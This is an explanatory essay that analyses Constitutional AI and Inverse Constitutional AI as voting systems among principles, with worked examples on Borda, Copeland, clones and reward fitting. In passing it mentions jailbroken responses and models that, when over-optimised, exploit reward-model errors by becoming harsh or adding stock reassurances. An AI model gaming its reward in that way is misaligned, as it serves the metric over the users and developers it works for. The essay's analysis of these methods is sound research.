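# AI training principles as voters: a social choice analysis

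## Principles as voters: terms and a running example

Principle-based training methods shape a language model's behavior using a written list of principles, such as "choose the less harmful response" or "choose the more honest response". An automated process judges the model's outputs against the list and adjusts the model towards those that do well. The best-known of these methods is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and which gave the list its usual name, a constitution. The principles often conflict. For example, a refusal may be the safest answer to a question but also the least useful. The training process has to resolve these conflicts in some way. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one decision, has dealt with similar problems since the eighteenth century, though mostly with rankings from people rather than principles. Its concepts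 can be used to describe precisely how a given training method resolves conflicts and what is lost in doing so.

### From a written principle to a trained model

For each of many prompts, developers collect candidate responses from a language model. A second model, the feedback model, then takes a prompt, two of the responses and one or more principles, and judges which response satisfies the principles better. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes a version of this in Constitutional AI, where the responses are labeled A and B and developers record the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter. (In an earlier stage, the model repeatedly rewrites its own answers, each time to fit a sampled principle. This stage involves no comparison and so no vote.) Other methods instead score how well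 a single response meets a given principle.

No set of verdicts can cover every response that a model might write. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the verdicts, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The standard way to do this is the Bradley-Terry fit, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

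P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r(y) is the reward of response y. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Fitting chooses the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write high-reward responses more often, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same steps, except that human raters give the verdicts.

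In voting terms, the principles are the voters and the responses are the alternatives. The feedback model fills in the ballots, and a profile is the full set of rankings that the principles give to the same responses. The voting rule is the rest of the pipeline, which turns ballots into labels, labels into rewards and rewards into behaviour. A developer may never have thought of this as a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the general point that in machine learning, loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, act as implicit aggregation rules. In AI training, "constitution" means the set of principles, and so the voters, but writers on Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose 1951 work began modern social choice theory, sometimes use the word for the aggregation rule itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

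A principle prefers response A to response B if the feedback model judges that A satisfies it better. Treating principles as voters assumes that each principle can compare any two responses and that its comparisons form a ranking. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. A principle about medical advice has no bearing on two sonnets, so the algorithm in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) lets each principle vote A, B or "N/A". A feedback model could also put A above B, B above C and C above A on the same principle, and those comparisons don't form a ranking.

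### Where the idea comes from

The analogy is older than language models. In *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, Arrow and Raynaud (1986) considered an industrial manager who must rank many options by many criteria, some of which conflict or lack a common measure. They argued for solving this problem from axioms, where practice relied on rules of thumb. In *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding*, Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008) cite that book for the observation that one can move between social choice and multicriteria decision-making by swapping "voter" with "criterion" and "candidate" with "action".

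Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the same idea to the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists share five criteria for choosing between theories (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) but that there is no single correct way to weight them. Okasha treated each criterion as an individual with its own ranking of the theories, and asked whether Arrow's impossibility theorem therefore applies to science. He also faced an early version of the incompleteness problem. If a theory's scope is the set of its consequences, then two theories whose consequences merely overlap cannot be ranked for scope. He defended completeness as a reasonable idealisation, no worse than economists' assumption that people's preferences are complete.

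Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) introduced ethical principles to this discussion in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. They asked whether, when people and machines decide together, ethical principles could be modelled "just like the preferences of another dummy agent" or would have to be treated differently. Their own proposal leans towards different treatment, with the basic ethical laws as hard constraints that rule out an option however many agents want it. This makes it a rival to treating principles as voters.

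Conitzer and colleagues applied the idea to training language models in a short section titled "Principles as Voters". They observe that nothing in social choice theory requires voters to be human, and cautiously suggest that in some applications, "possibly including Constitutional AI", we might regard ethical principles as the voters. They cite the three earlier works as precedents or parallels, add that people could choose the principles by an earlier vote, and sketch a system that would learn one rating per principle and then learn how to combine the ratings. They prove nothing about how a vote among principles would behave. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter without this caution and prove theorems about which training set-ups respect the voters' unanimous verdicts.

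### Five principles and three responses

Suppose a user asks how much wine is safe with a prescribed sleeping pill. Response A gives no amount, explains the danger of mixing the two and refers the user to a pharmacist. Response B gives an amount with a clear warning. Response C gives the same amount in a muddled paragraph with no warning. A constitution's five principles might rank the responses as follows.

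| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the less harmful response | A | B | C |
| Choose the response that is more honest about uncertainty | A | B | C |
| Choose the response less likely to pass for a doctor's advice | A | B | C |
| Choose the more helpful response | B | C | A |
| Choose the less evasive response | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by three principles to two, and B beats C by five to none. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. Each profile has at most one Condorcet winner, and some have none.

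A is the Condorcet winner, but whether a good rule should choose it is less clear than that title suggests. A wins every contest by a bare majority, yet two of the five principles put it last, and none puts B lower than second. Bouyssou and colleagues raise the same concern with a starker example, an election with 26 candidates in which 51 voters rank candidate a first, the other 49 rank a last, and all 100 rank b second. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, but b looks like the better compromise.

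Several rules recur in the analysis of training methods. A random dictatorship draws one voter by lot and follows that voter's ranking. A response's Borda score is the number of pairwise wins it has over other responses across all ballots, so with three responses each ballot gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win and ignores the margins, so a three-to-two win counts as much as a five-to-none win. A weighted score rule multiplies each principle's numerical score by a weight and adds the results. It requires information that the table lacks, since a ranking does not show how much less harmful A is than B. Under lexical priority the principles stand in a fixed order, and a lower one counts only between responses that every higher one ranks equally. Harmlessness might come first,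 with helpfulness deciding only between equally harmless responses. Okasha discusses a version for scientific theories with fit to the data on top, and notes that someone has to place every criterion in the order, which is often unclear below the first place.

### The axioms

An axiom in social choice theory is a demand on a rule, and a disputable one. Arrow himself called his conditions value judgments.

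Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the rule must rank it higher. Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate this with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, three standards that Anthropic has used. A response that is better than another on all three should get the higher reward. In the table, the axiom requires only that B rank above C. They argue that the axiom matters more when the voters are principles, because a handful of principles may often agree unanimously about a pair, whereas a large pool of raters seldom will.

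Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the verdict between two responses to depend only on how the voters compare those two. Suppose the bottom two ballots in the table changed from B, C, A to B, A, C. Each voter would still rank A and B in the same order, and the split would still be three to two, so a rule that satisfies IIA must return the same verdict between them.

Under anonymity, the outcome does not depend on which voter cast which ballot. If the harmlessness and helpfulness principles swapped rankings, the result would stay the same. This rules out dictators, tie-breaking votes for particular voters and, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, giving some voters more weight than others. They leave open whether AI training should follow this democratic norm, and a developer who cares more about harm than about evasiveness has an obvious reason to reject it.

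A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get an outcome it prefers by casting a false ballot. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which a rule averages scores out of ten. The honest scores for a response are 3, 6 and 6, with a mean of 5. If the first voter reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that this voter thinks is right. The arithmetic is the same if the voters are three principles, but a principle cannot lie, so the false score would have to come from a person or model that fills in the ballot.

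A pipeline can contain clones, or near-duplicates, of both responses and principles. A response clone is a paraphrase of another response, and chatbots often produce them. Independence of response clones requires that adding a clone not affect the contest among the other responses. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of a rule that fails this requirement. In a group choosing a restaurant, 52% prefer the Chinese one to the Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split into 26% and 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under a rule that counts only first-place votes.

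A principle clone is another wording of a standard already on the list. If we add two rewordings of "choose the more helpful response" to the table, each with the ranking B, C, A, then B now beats A by four to three. The closest established notion is false-name-proofness, which requires that no one gain by participating under several names. Anonymity doesn't protect against clones, because under it each copy counts as a full voter.

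Arrow's theorem has two further conditions. Non-dictatorship means that there is no single principle whose strict preferences the rule always follows. Unrestricted domain means that the rule returns an answer for every possible profile, including ones that a given constitution may never produce.

### Label, reward model and output

The analysis depends on where in the pipeline one looks for the rule. A single label is a decision between two responses, based on the principles consulted about them. The training run in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) drew one principle at random for each comparison, while the algorithm in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* takes a majority among the principles that vote. If the feedback model is given only the two responses, both procedures satisfy IIA almost trivially, because a third response cannot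 affect the decision.

The fitted reward model pools many such labels and can depart from all of them. Condorcet's voting paradox, described in 1785, is the plainest example. Suppose three principles rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majority labels then put A above B, B above C and C above A, each by two to one. No three rewards can reproduce that cycle. If the three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, even though every comparison had a clear majority. The reward model also assigns rewards to responses that no principle compared, so an axiom that holds for the labelled pairs may fail elsewhere.

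The trained model's output depends on how it behaved before this training as well as on reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that even if a reward model has desirable properties, the behaviour of the model trained with it may lack them. In the idealised case, they give the trained model's probability of writing response y as proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the reward for y and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher reward.

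For example, suppose the rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, which respects the unanimous preference for B over C, and the untrained model writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. With β at 1, the trained model writes A about 20% of the time, B 36% and C 44%. C remains the most common response even though all five principles rank it below B. With β at 3, the shares are about 51%, 34% and 15%, in the same order as the rewards. At both settings, the relative change in each share follows the order of the rewards. With β at 1, A's share doubles, B's grows by about a fifth and C's shrinks by about a quarter.

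## Constitutional AI: one randomly drawn principle labels each comparison

In the first Constitutional AI experiments, the researchers drew one principle at random for each pair of responses, and that principle alone decided the label. In voting terms, this is a random dictatorship, which has several attractive properties. But the reward model fitted to the labels follows a different rule, the Borda count, and can favour a response that most of the principles reject.

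### The labelling procedure of 2022

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a language model the rest. For each prompt, a model trained in the earlier self-revision stage wrote two responses. The feedback model, usually a pretrained language model with no further training, received the conversation, the two responses, and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The researchers rescaled the probabilities it gave the two responses so that they added up to one, and used them as the label.

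This is called a soft label. A hard label records only which response won, while a soft label of 0.7 trains the reward model to predict a 70% chance of a win. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in these experiments. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

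In a variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering. By the end of its reasoning it had usually settled on one response, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower one. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

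The sixteen principles all concern harmlessness in a broad sense, and many overlap. One is to choose the less harmful response, with attention to illegal or immoral activity. Another is to choose the response that sounds more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. Two are to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response and differ in little more than word order, so that standard had a one-in-eight chance of deciding each label. Its criteria can also conflict: if one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, the feedback model has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness before the vote, and no voting rule describes how it does so.

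The reward model also learned from 135,296 comparisons, on a separate set of prompts, in which people had chosen the more helpful response. Most of the pressure towards helpfulness came from these comparisons. The running example simplifies this by putting harmlessness and helpfulness on a single list.

Bai and colleagues report that drawing from sixteen principles made the reward model "notably more robust" than using the same principle for every label. They call this a qualitative finding, give no figures, and do not relate robustness to any property that a voting axiom would describe. They did measure the effect of using more principles in the self-revision stage and found no significant change in harmlessness scores.

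These were research models. A year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* drew at random from four principles for each of five unwanted traits. Neither paper is evidence of how Anthropic or any other developer labels comparisons today, so the analysis below applies to the procedure as published.

### Each label is a random dictatorship

We assume for now that labels are hard. In the earlier question about wine and sleeping pills, three of the five principles prefer the cautious response A to the informative response B, so a label on that pair favours A with probability 60%. The same is true for A against the muddled response C. All five principles prefer B to C, so every label on that pair favours B.

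At this level the rule satisfies Pareto optimality, because any principle drawn will share a unanimous preference. It satisfies anonymity, because each principle has the same chance of being drawn. It satisfies IIA in a probabilistic form, because the chance that A beats B depends only on how many principles prefer A to B. It is also strategyproof, because a false ballot matters only when its principle is drawn, and then it can only replace the response that the principle prefers with the other one. Gibbard's theorems, discussed later, show how few rules have this property. The rule does not protect against clones of principles, since each copy makes the shared preference more likely to be drawn. It also does not reliably follow the majority, since 40% of the labels on A and B go against it.

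The procedure departs slightly from strict dictatorship. Before each question, the feedback model's prompt included several worked examples of the labelling task, each with its own randomly drawn principle, and these could have somewhat influenced the answer.

If a single principle were dictator over all three pairs, the labels would form a consistent ranking. Constitutional AI draws again for each comparison, so the labels can contradict one another even though every principle is consistent. In the example, harmlessness might be drawn for the first pair, giving A over B, and helpfulness for another, giving C over A. Since every principle ranks B over C, the three labels then form a cycle. The probability of this is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Bai and colleagues labelled only one pair per prompt, so contradictions could arise only between the labels of similar prompts.

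### Why the reward model counts Borda scores

The reward model has to turn these labels into one number per response. If nothing restricts the rewards it can assign, it provably ranks the responses by Borda score.

Take one prompt and suppose that developers compare every pair of its responses equally often, with as many labels as they like. Let p(y, z) be the share of labels on y and z that y wins. A Bradley-Terry fit chooses the rewards that minimise

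L(r) = −Σ p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward is zero. For response y, this gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z)

with both sums running over the other responses z. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for y when it meets each of the others once. The right side is the number it actually achieves on average, which is its Borda score divided by the number of principles. The fit therefore has to get each response's total number of wins right, but it can be wrong about any particular pair.

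We add σ(0) = 1/2, the term for y compared with itself, to both sides. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) sums over every response z. The function f is the same for every y and increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof needs a finite minimum, which doesn't exist if a response loses every labeled comparison, because lowering that response's reward always improves the fit. Developers avoid this by adding a penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) · Σ r(y)². *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, each response's actual average win rate equals its fitted rate plus λ times its reward. That sum also rises with the reward, so the rewards still rank responses by Borda score.

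The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for total wins to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the comparisons actually came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF.

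Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. Their main examples involve human raters with different preferences, but they also include data labelled by different criteria. A randomly drawn principle is hidden context in this sense, because the reward model is given the prompt, the responses and the label, but not the principle. The model therefore treats disagreement between principles the same way as noise in a single judgment.

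They also propose a remedy: train a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. On a public dataset that mixes human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the spread of the distribution showed where the two objectives conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide spread made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, in which a user's trick had got past the safety training. Constitutional AI would allow a simpler remedy, because the developer knows which principle produced each label and so need not hide that context from the reward model.

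The theorem describes an ideal case. In practice, training data is limited and the reward model scores all prompts with one set of parameters, so changing one response's reward affects others. With a single label per prompt, as in 2022, wins can only be counted across prompts that the model treats as similar. Restricted reward models can even contradict a unanimous preference, which a Borda count never does. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the training objective's target, which a particular reward model may miss.

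### How the Condorcet winner loses

In the running example, A's Borda score is 6, B's is 7 and C's is 2. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first on both measures, although A wins 60% of the labels that compare A with B.

| Pair | Share of labels | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

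No set of three rewards can match all the labels, because B does far better than A against C but loses to A directly. The fit matches each response's total share of the labels and spreads the errors across the pairs. A's two predicted shares add up to 120%, as its actual shares do, but its predicted share against B is below 50%, even though A wins more than half of those labels.

If developers had never sampled C, the fit would have had to match only the 60% preference for A over B. A's reward would then exceed B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and A would win. IIA also fails when the set of responses stays fixed. If the two helpfulness principles ranked the responses B, A, C, as in the earlier illustration of IIA, the Borda scores would become 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, and A would come first.

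Writers disagree about whether this counts against the Borda rule. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use a profile with the same structure, involving three colours and five people. They regard the outcome as a defect of RLHF because they think a method should return an option that the majority ranks first. They recommend maximal lotteries, a rule that assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other assignment would beat it in a majority contest on average. This rule would give A a probability of 100% in the running example. If three responses formed a symmetric cycle, it would give each a probability of one third.

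On the other side, Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule ranks broadly acceptable responses above those that divide the voters, which favours B as the compromise. The usual complaint is that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Maskin goes further in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that IIA itself is too strict because it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly voters prefer one option to another. He shows that a weaker condition that allows for this, together with several widely accepted axioms, is satisfied only by the Borda count. The example lends his argument some support. The helpfulness principles rank even a muddled answer without a warning above A, which suggests a strong preference against A, whereas the three cautious principles place nothing between A and B.

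That defence depends on the third response, C, being an informative point of comparison. In a training pipeline, C is there because a language model happened to write it, and the model might have written it once or twenty times.

### Copies of a response can change the winner

Whether A or B has the higher Borda score depends on how often C appears. Suppose the responses being compared include many versions of A, B and C, and that the feedback model is evenly split between two versions of the same response. B wins 40% of its labels against versions of A, 50% against versions of B and 100% against versions of C. A wins 50%, 60% and 60% respectively. B's win rate is therefore 10 percentage points lower than A's against versions of A or B and 40 points higher against versions of C, so B has the higher Borda score only if versions of C make up more than a fifth of the responses.

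With one version of each response, C's share is a third and B wins. With four versions of A and one each of B and C, C's share falls to a sixth and A wins. A also wins with four versions of B and one each of A and C, so adding versions of B makes B lose. In Constitutional AI, the model that writes the candidate responses determines these shares, so the way it tends to phrase responses can change which one wins, even when the conflicting principles have nothing to do with phrasing.

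Under the classical definition in voting theory, two alternatives are clones if no voter ranks anything else between them, which covers more than paraphrases. B and C in the running example are clones by this definition, even though all five principles distinguish between them, and adding C to a contest between A and B is a textbook violation of independence of clones.

Procaccia and colleagues use a narrower notion of clones that suits generated text. Two responses are approximate clones if they are close under some measure of similarity and all voters value them about equally, such as a sentence and a copy with one adjective replaced by a synonym. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding one barely changes the rewards of the existing responses and the clone receives nearly the same reward as the original. The standard fit does not meet this requirement, which is stricter than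 the classical axiom because that axiom concerns only the winner.

Procaccia and colleagues' alternative weights each candidate response by its chance of being the nearest candidate to a random point in the space of possible responses. Ten paraphrases that are close together therefore share the weight that a single response would have had there. The fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. They prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if preferences change smoothly across the space. In an experiment with one prompt and language models as raters, adding clones affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

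If A, B and C each stand for a third of the space, the weighted fit keeps B ahead of A no matter how many paraphrases of either answer the language model writes. B's weighted win rate stays near 63% and A's near 57%. But B leads only because C's region is larger than a fifth of the space. The rule now depends on how someone chose to measure similarity between texts, not on how often the model wrote each kind of answer. Halpern and colleagues identify this choice of measure as the remaining burden of the method. They add that exact copies don't change the result of maximal lotteries, but even an arbitrarily close paraphrase can.

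### A response that no principle prefers to B

The last step of the pipeline trains the model to favour responses with higher rewards. Suppose the untrained model writes A, B and C equally often, and β, which sets how strongly training pushes towards reward, is 1. By the idealised formula given earlier, the trained model writes A about 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%.

Every principle ranks B above C, and so does the reward model, but about one answer in nine is still C. A random dictatorship over whole responses would draw one principle and give its top-ranked answer, producing A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. So the pipeline as a whole is not a random dictatorship, even though each of its labels comes from one.

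Stronger training reduces the problem. With β at 3, C's share falls below 1%, while B's rises to about 71%. But stronger training also leads the model to exploit the reward model's errors. Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances to most of their replies to those users.

### Averaging the principles, and the weight of confidence

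Drawing one principle per label adds noise that the developer could avoid. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* suggests that evaluating each pair under every principle and averaging the resulting probabilities might produce better data, though it would take a great deal of computation. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

In theory the two procedures aim at the same rewards. If a label has the value t, its contribution to the loss is

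−t · log σ(d) − (1 − t) · log σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the two rewards. This expression is linear in t, so its average over many random labels is the same as its value at the average label. Drawing one principle at a time gives A a label of 1 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest. Averaging gives 0.6 every time. With unlimited data the best-fitting rewards are identical, and everything above about Borda scores and clones applies to both.

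Randomly drawn labels are noisier than averaged ones. Estimating that 60% to within a standard error of five percentage points takes about 96 randomly drawn labels, whereas one averaged label gives it exactly from five judgments. But averaging isn't necessarily the better use of a fixed number of judgments. With sixteen principles, averaging over the prompts of the 2022 experiment would have required about 2.9 million judgments instead of 182,831. The same 2.9 million judgments could have labelled sixteen times as many pairs by random draw. Since a reward model has to generalise to responses it has never seen, labelling more pairs may help more than labelling fewer pairs exactly. Bai and colleagues tried a related kind of averaging, over five samples of step-by-step reasoning, and found a small gain in accuracy on a test of 438 comparisons.

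The average must also not be rounded, because recording the 60% as a win for A would turn it into a majority vote, which leads to the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule. Constitutional AI, as Bai and colleagues describe it, uses soft labels from one randomly drawn principle and takes no majority vote, although Halpern and colleagues list it among the pipelines that round their labels.

Soft labels also change how much each principle counts. So far each principle has cast a full vote for one response, but with soft labels its influence depends on how far the feedback model's probability is from 50%. Suppose the three cautious principles favour A over B with 60% confidence, and the two helpfulness principles favour B with 95% confidence. The average label for A is (3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.05) / 5, or 0.38, so B now wins the direct comparison although three of the five principles favour A. Each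 helpfulness principle has 4.5 times the influence of each cautious one. The rule is still anonymous, because the result would be the same if the principles swapped probabilities.

Confidence measures how sure the feedback model is that one response satisfies the principle better, not how important the difference is. The model can be certain that one response is very slightly more helpful, or unsure which of two responses carries a grave risk. A vaguely worded principle that leaves the model near 50% on most pairs loses most of its influence, however important its authors thought it was.

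Even if confidence rose with the size of the difference, the average would not recover the principles' mean scores. A probability cannot go above 100%, so under a Bradley-Terry model a difference of 10 points and one of 100 points produce almost the same label. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that, even with just two voters whose rewards differ, no method that uses only the pooled comparisons can reliably recover their average reward, however much data it has.

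Clamping partly restores equality among the principles. When step-by-step reasoning drives nearly every probability to 0 or 1 and the developer then moves it to 0.4 or 0.6, each principle again carries about the same weight. In the running example, the average labels become 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for A over C and 0.6 for B over C. The rewards stay in the same order, but the gaps shrink, and A is now about 0.21 above C and B about 0.27 above C. If the model gives all three responses equal probability before this training and β is 1, C's share of the output rises from 11% to about 28%, so the developer has to optimise the reward more strongly to get the same behaviour.

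## Inverse Constitutional AI: a majority vote among principles

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels, while Inverse Constitutional AI works backwards from labels people have already given to find a short list of principles that would reproduce them. In a 2026 version of the method, each principle votes on a pair of responses, and the majority predicts the label. With two responses, majority voting has an axiomatic justification that no other rule has. With three or more, it can pick a different winner than drawing principles at random would, and the majority preferences can form a cycle.

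### How the principles vote

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as compression, where the goal is to find at most n principles that best enable a language model to reproduce the original choices. A language model first proposes principles that would explain the choices in individual comparisons. The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The feedback model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records a vote for the first response, a vote for the second, or "not relevant". By default, the algorithm drops principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

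These votes only select the principles. To label a new pair, Findeis and colleagues give a language model the whole constitution and ask which response is better, so no explicit rule settles conflicts between principles. They tested this on AlpacaEval's 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. GPT-4o reproduced the human choices about as well with a constitution as without one, since its preferences were already close to the human ones. When the researchers reversed every human choice, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels using a constitution and 27% without one. In a larger test, the figures were 61% and 34%.

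The successor, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compares majority voting with other ways of deciding: a language-model judge, a lexical rule that follows the most accurate principle that applies, and two kinds of learned decision tree. It also discards weak candidate principles early and rewrites middling ones using the comparisons they got wrong.

### Choosing the voters

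A greedy algorithm chooses the thirty principles in the constitution for the majority vote. The feedback model first records a vote of A, B or "N/A" for every candidate principle on every training comparison. The constitution starts empty. At each step the algorithm tries adding each remaining candidate, takes a majority vote on all the training comparisons, and keeps the candidate that gives the most correct labels. Only votes for A or B count, and a tie goes to A. The algorithm never removes a principle, and it adds the best remaining candidate even if accuracy falls.

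For example, suppose there are two near-identical principles, P and P′, a different principle Q, and five training comparisons.

| Principle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | right | right | right | wrong | N/A |
| P′ | right | right | right | wrong | N/A |
| Q | N/A | N/A | wrong | right | right |

The researchers swap the two responses and flip the votes to reduce the effect of position. If each pair counts in both orders, a tie earns half a point because it yields one correct label and one incorrect one. P alone then scores 3.5 out of 5. Adding P′ leaves the score at 3.5, while adding Q raises it to 4. The algorithm therefore picks Q second, although Q alone scores only 3. Ranking by correct votes minus incorrect ones would have put P′ ahead of Q.

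Greedy selection gives some protection against cloned principles when the voters are chosen, but none afterwards, because any copy that gets in has a full vote. In the experiments, it produced more varied constitutions than ranking by individual quality, though accuracy on held-out comparisons differed by little more than a percentage point. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell as the constitution grew beyond twenty or thirty principles, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

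The table shows the share of held-out human choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over six language models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Majority, original principles | Majority, refined principles | Model judge, original principles | Model judge, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 61.3% | 67.2% | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
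| PRISM | 63.5% | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| All three | 60.7% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 65.5% |

With refined principles, the vote's accuracy was within one percentage point of the model judge's, a difference inside the margin of error. The lexical rule reached 62.5%. Despite their similar accuracy, the vote and the judge gave the same label on only 78% of comparisons, and on 73% with the original principles. Findeis and colleagues caution that the principles may not be the annotators' reasons for their choices, and that different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well.

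### May's theorem and the tie-break

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must return a win for A, a win for B or a tie for every set of ballots. It must be anonymous, meaning that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. It must be neutral, meaning that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. It must also be positively responsive, meaning that if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A, then A wins.

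The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of votes for A, votes for B and abstentions matter. If A and B have equally many votes, exchanging them leaves these numbers unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. If A has more votes, the result would be a tie if its surplus voters abstained. By positive responsiveness, A wins as soon as one of them votes for A, and still wins as the others are added.

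The vote in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* is anonymous and positively responsive, but breaking ties in favour of A violates neutrality. In the example about wine and sleeping pills, suppose the feedback model decides that the honesty principle does not apply to the choice between the cautious response A and the informative response B. The remaining votes split two to two, and A gets the label because it is listed first. If the informative response had been listed first, it would have won.

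A procedure that must always name a winner can't avoid this, because no anonymous and neutral rule can break an even split. But a training label can record a tie, and recording it as 0.5 would restore neutrality. Including the pair in both orders would do the same for a Bradley-Terry fit, because the two opposite labels cancel out.

May's conditions allow for abstentions, but abstentions mean that only some of the principles decide each comparison. On average across the models and datasets, an original principle applied to about 17% of held-out comparisons and a refined one to about 50%. So about five of the thirty original principles voted on a typical pair, compared with about fifteen of the thirty refined ones. With one model on AlpacaEval, at least half of the original principles never voted on a held-out pair.

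The feedback model determines which principles vote, and its prompt allows it to abstain only if a principle cannot apply to either response. Two different models agreed 83% of the time on whether an original principle applied. When both classified it as applicable, they agreed 72% of the time on which response was better. When the same model was run twice, these rates were 87% and 81%.

### Majority labels give the Copeland rule

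Neither paper trains a reward model on majority labels, though Findeis and colleagues suggest using constitutions to label new data. Suppose a developer trained one on majority labels from the five principles of the running example. Three of the principles prefer A to B, so every label on that pair favors A. The labels also always favor both A and B over the muddled response C. The reward model therefore ranks A first, whereas one trained on labels that each come from a single randomly drawn principle ranks B first.

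As before, the fit ranks responses by their total share of labels won. But a majority vote rounds each share to 0 or 1, so each response's total is now the number of majority contests it wins: 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Ranking by this number instead of the Borda score is the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) gives this result for human raters and concludes that a reward model trained on majority labels ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one.

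Rounding discards the size of each majority. Since all the labels on each pair now agree, the rewards stay finite only with the penalty described earlier. With the penalty's weight λ at 0.1, the rewards for A, B and C are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76. With λ at 0.01, they are about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. A beat B by three votes to two and B beat C unanimously, yet the two reward gaps are equal, and their size depends on λ.

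If the untrained model writes the three responses equally often, β is 1 and λ is 0.1, the model trained on majority labels writes A about 83% of the time, B 14% and C 2%. With sampled labels the shares were 38%, 51% and 11%. Majority labels therefore reduce the share of C, which every principle ranks below B, but they also more than double A's share even though A has a majority of only one vote.

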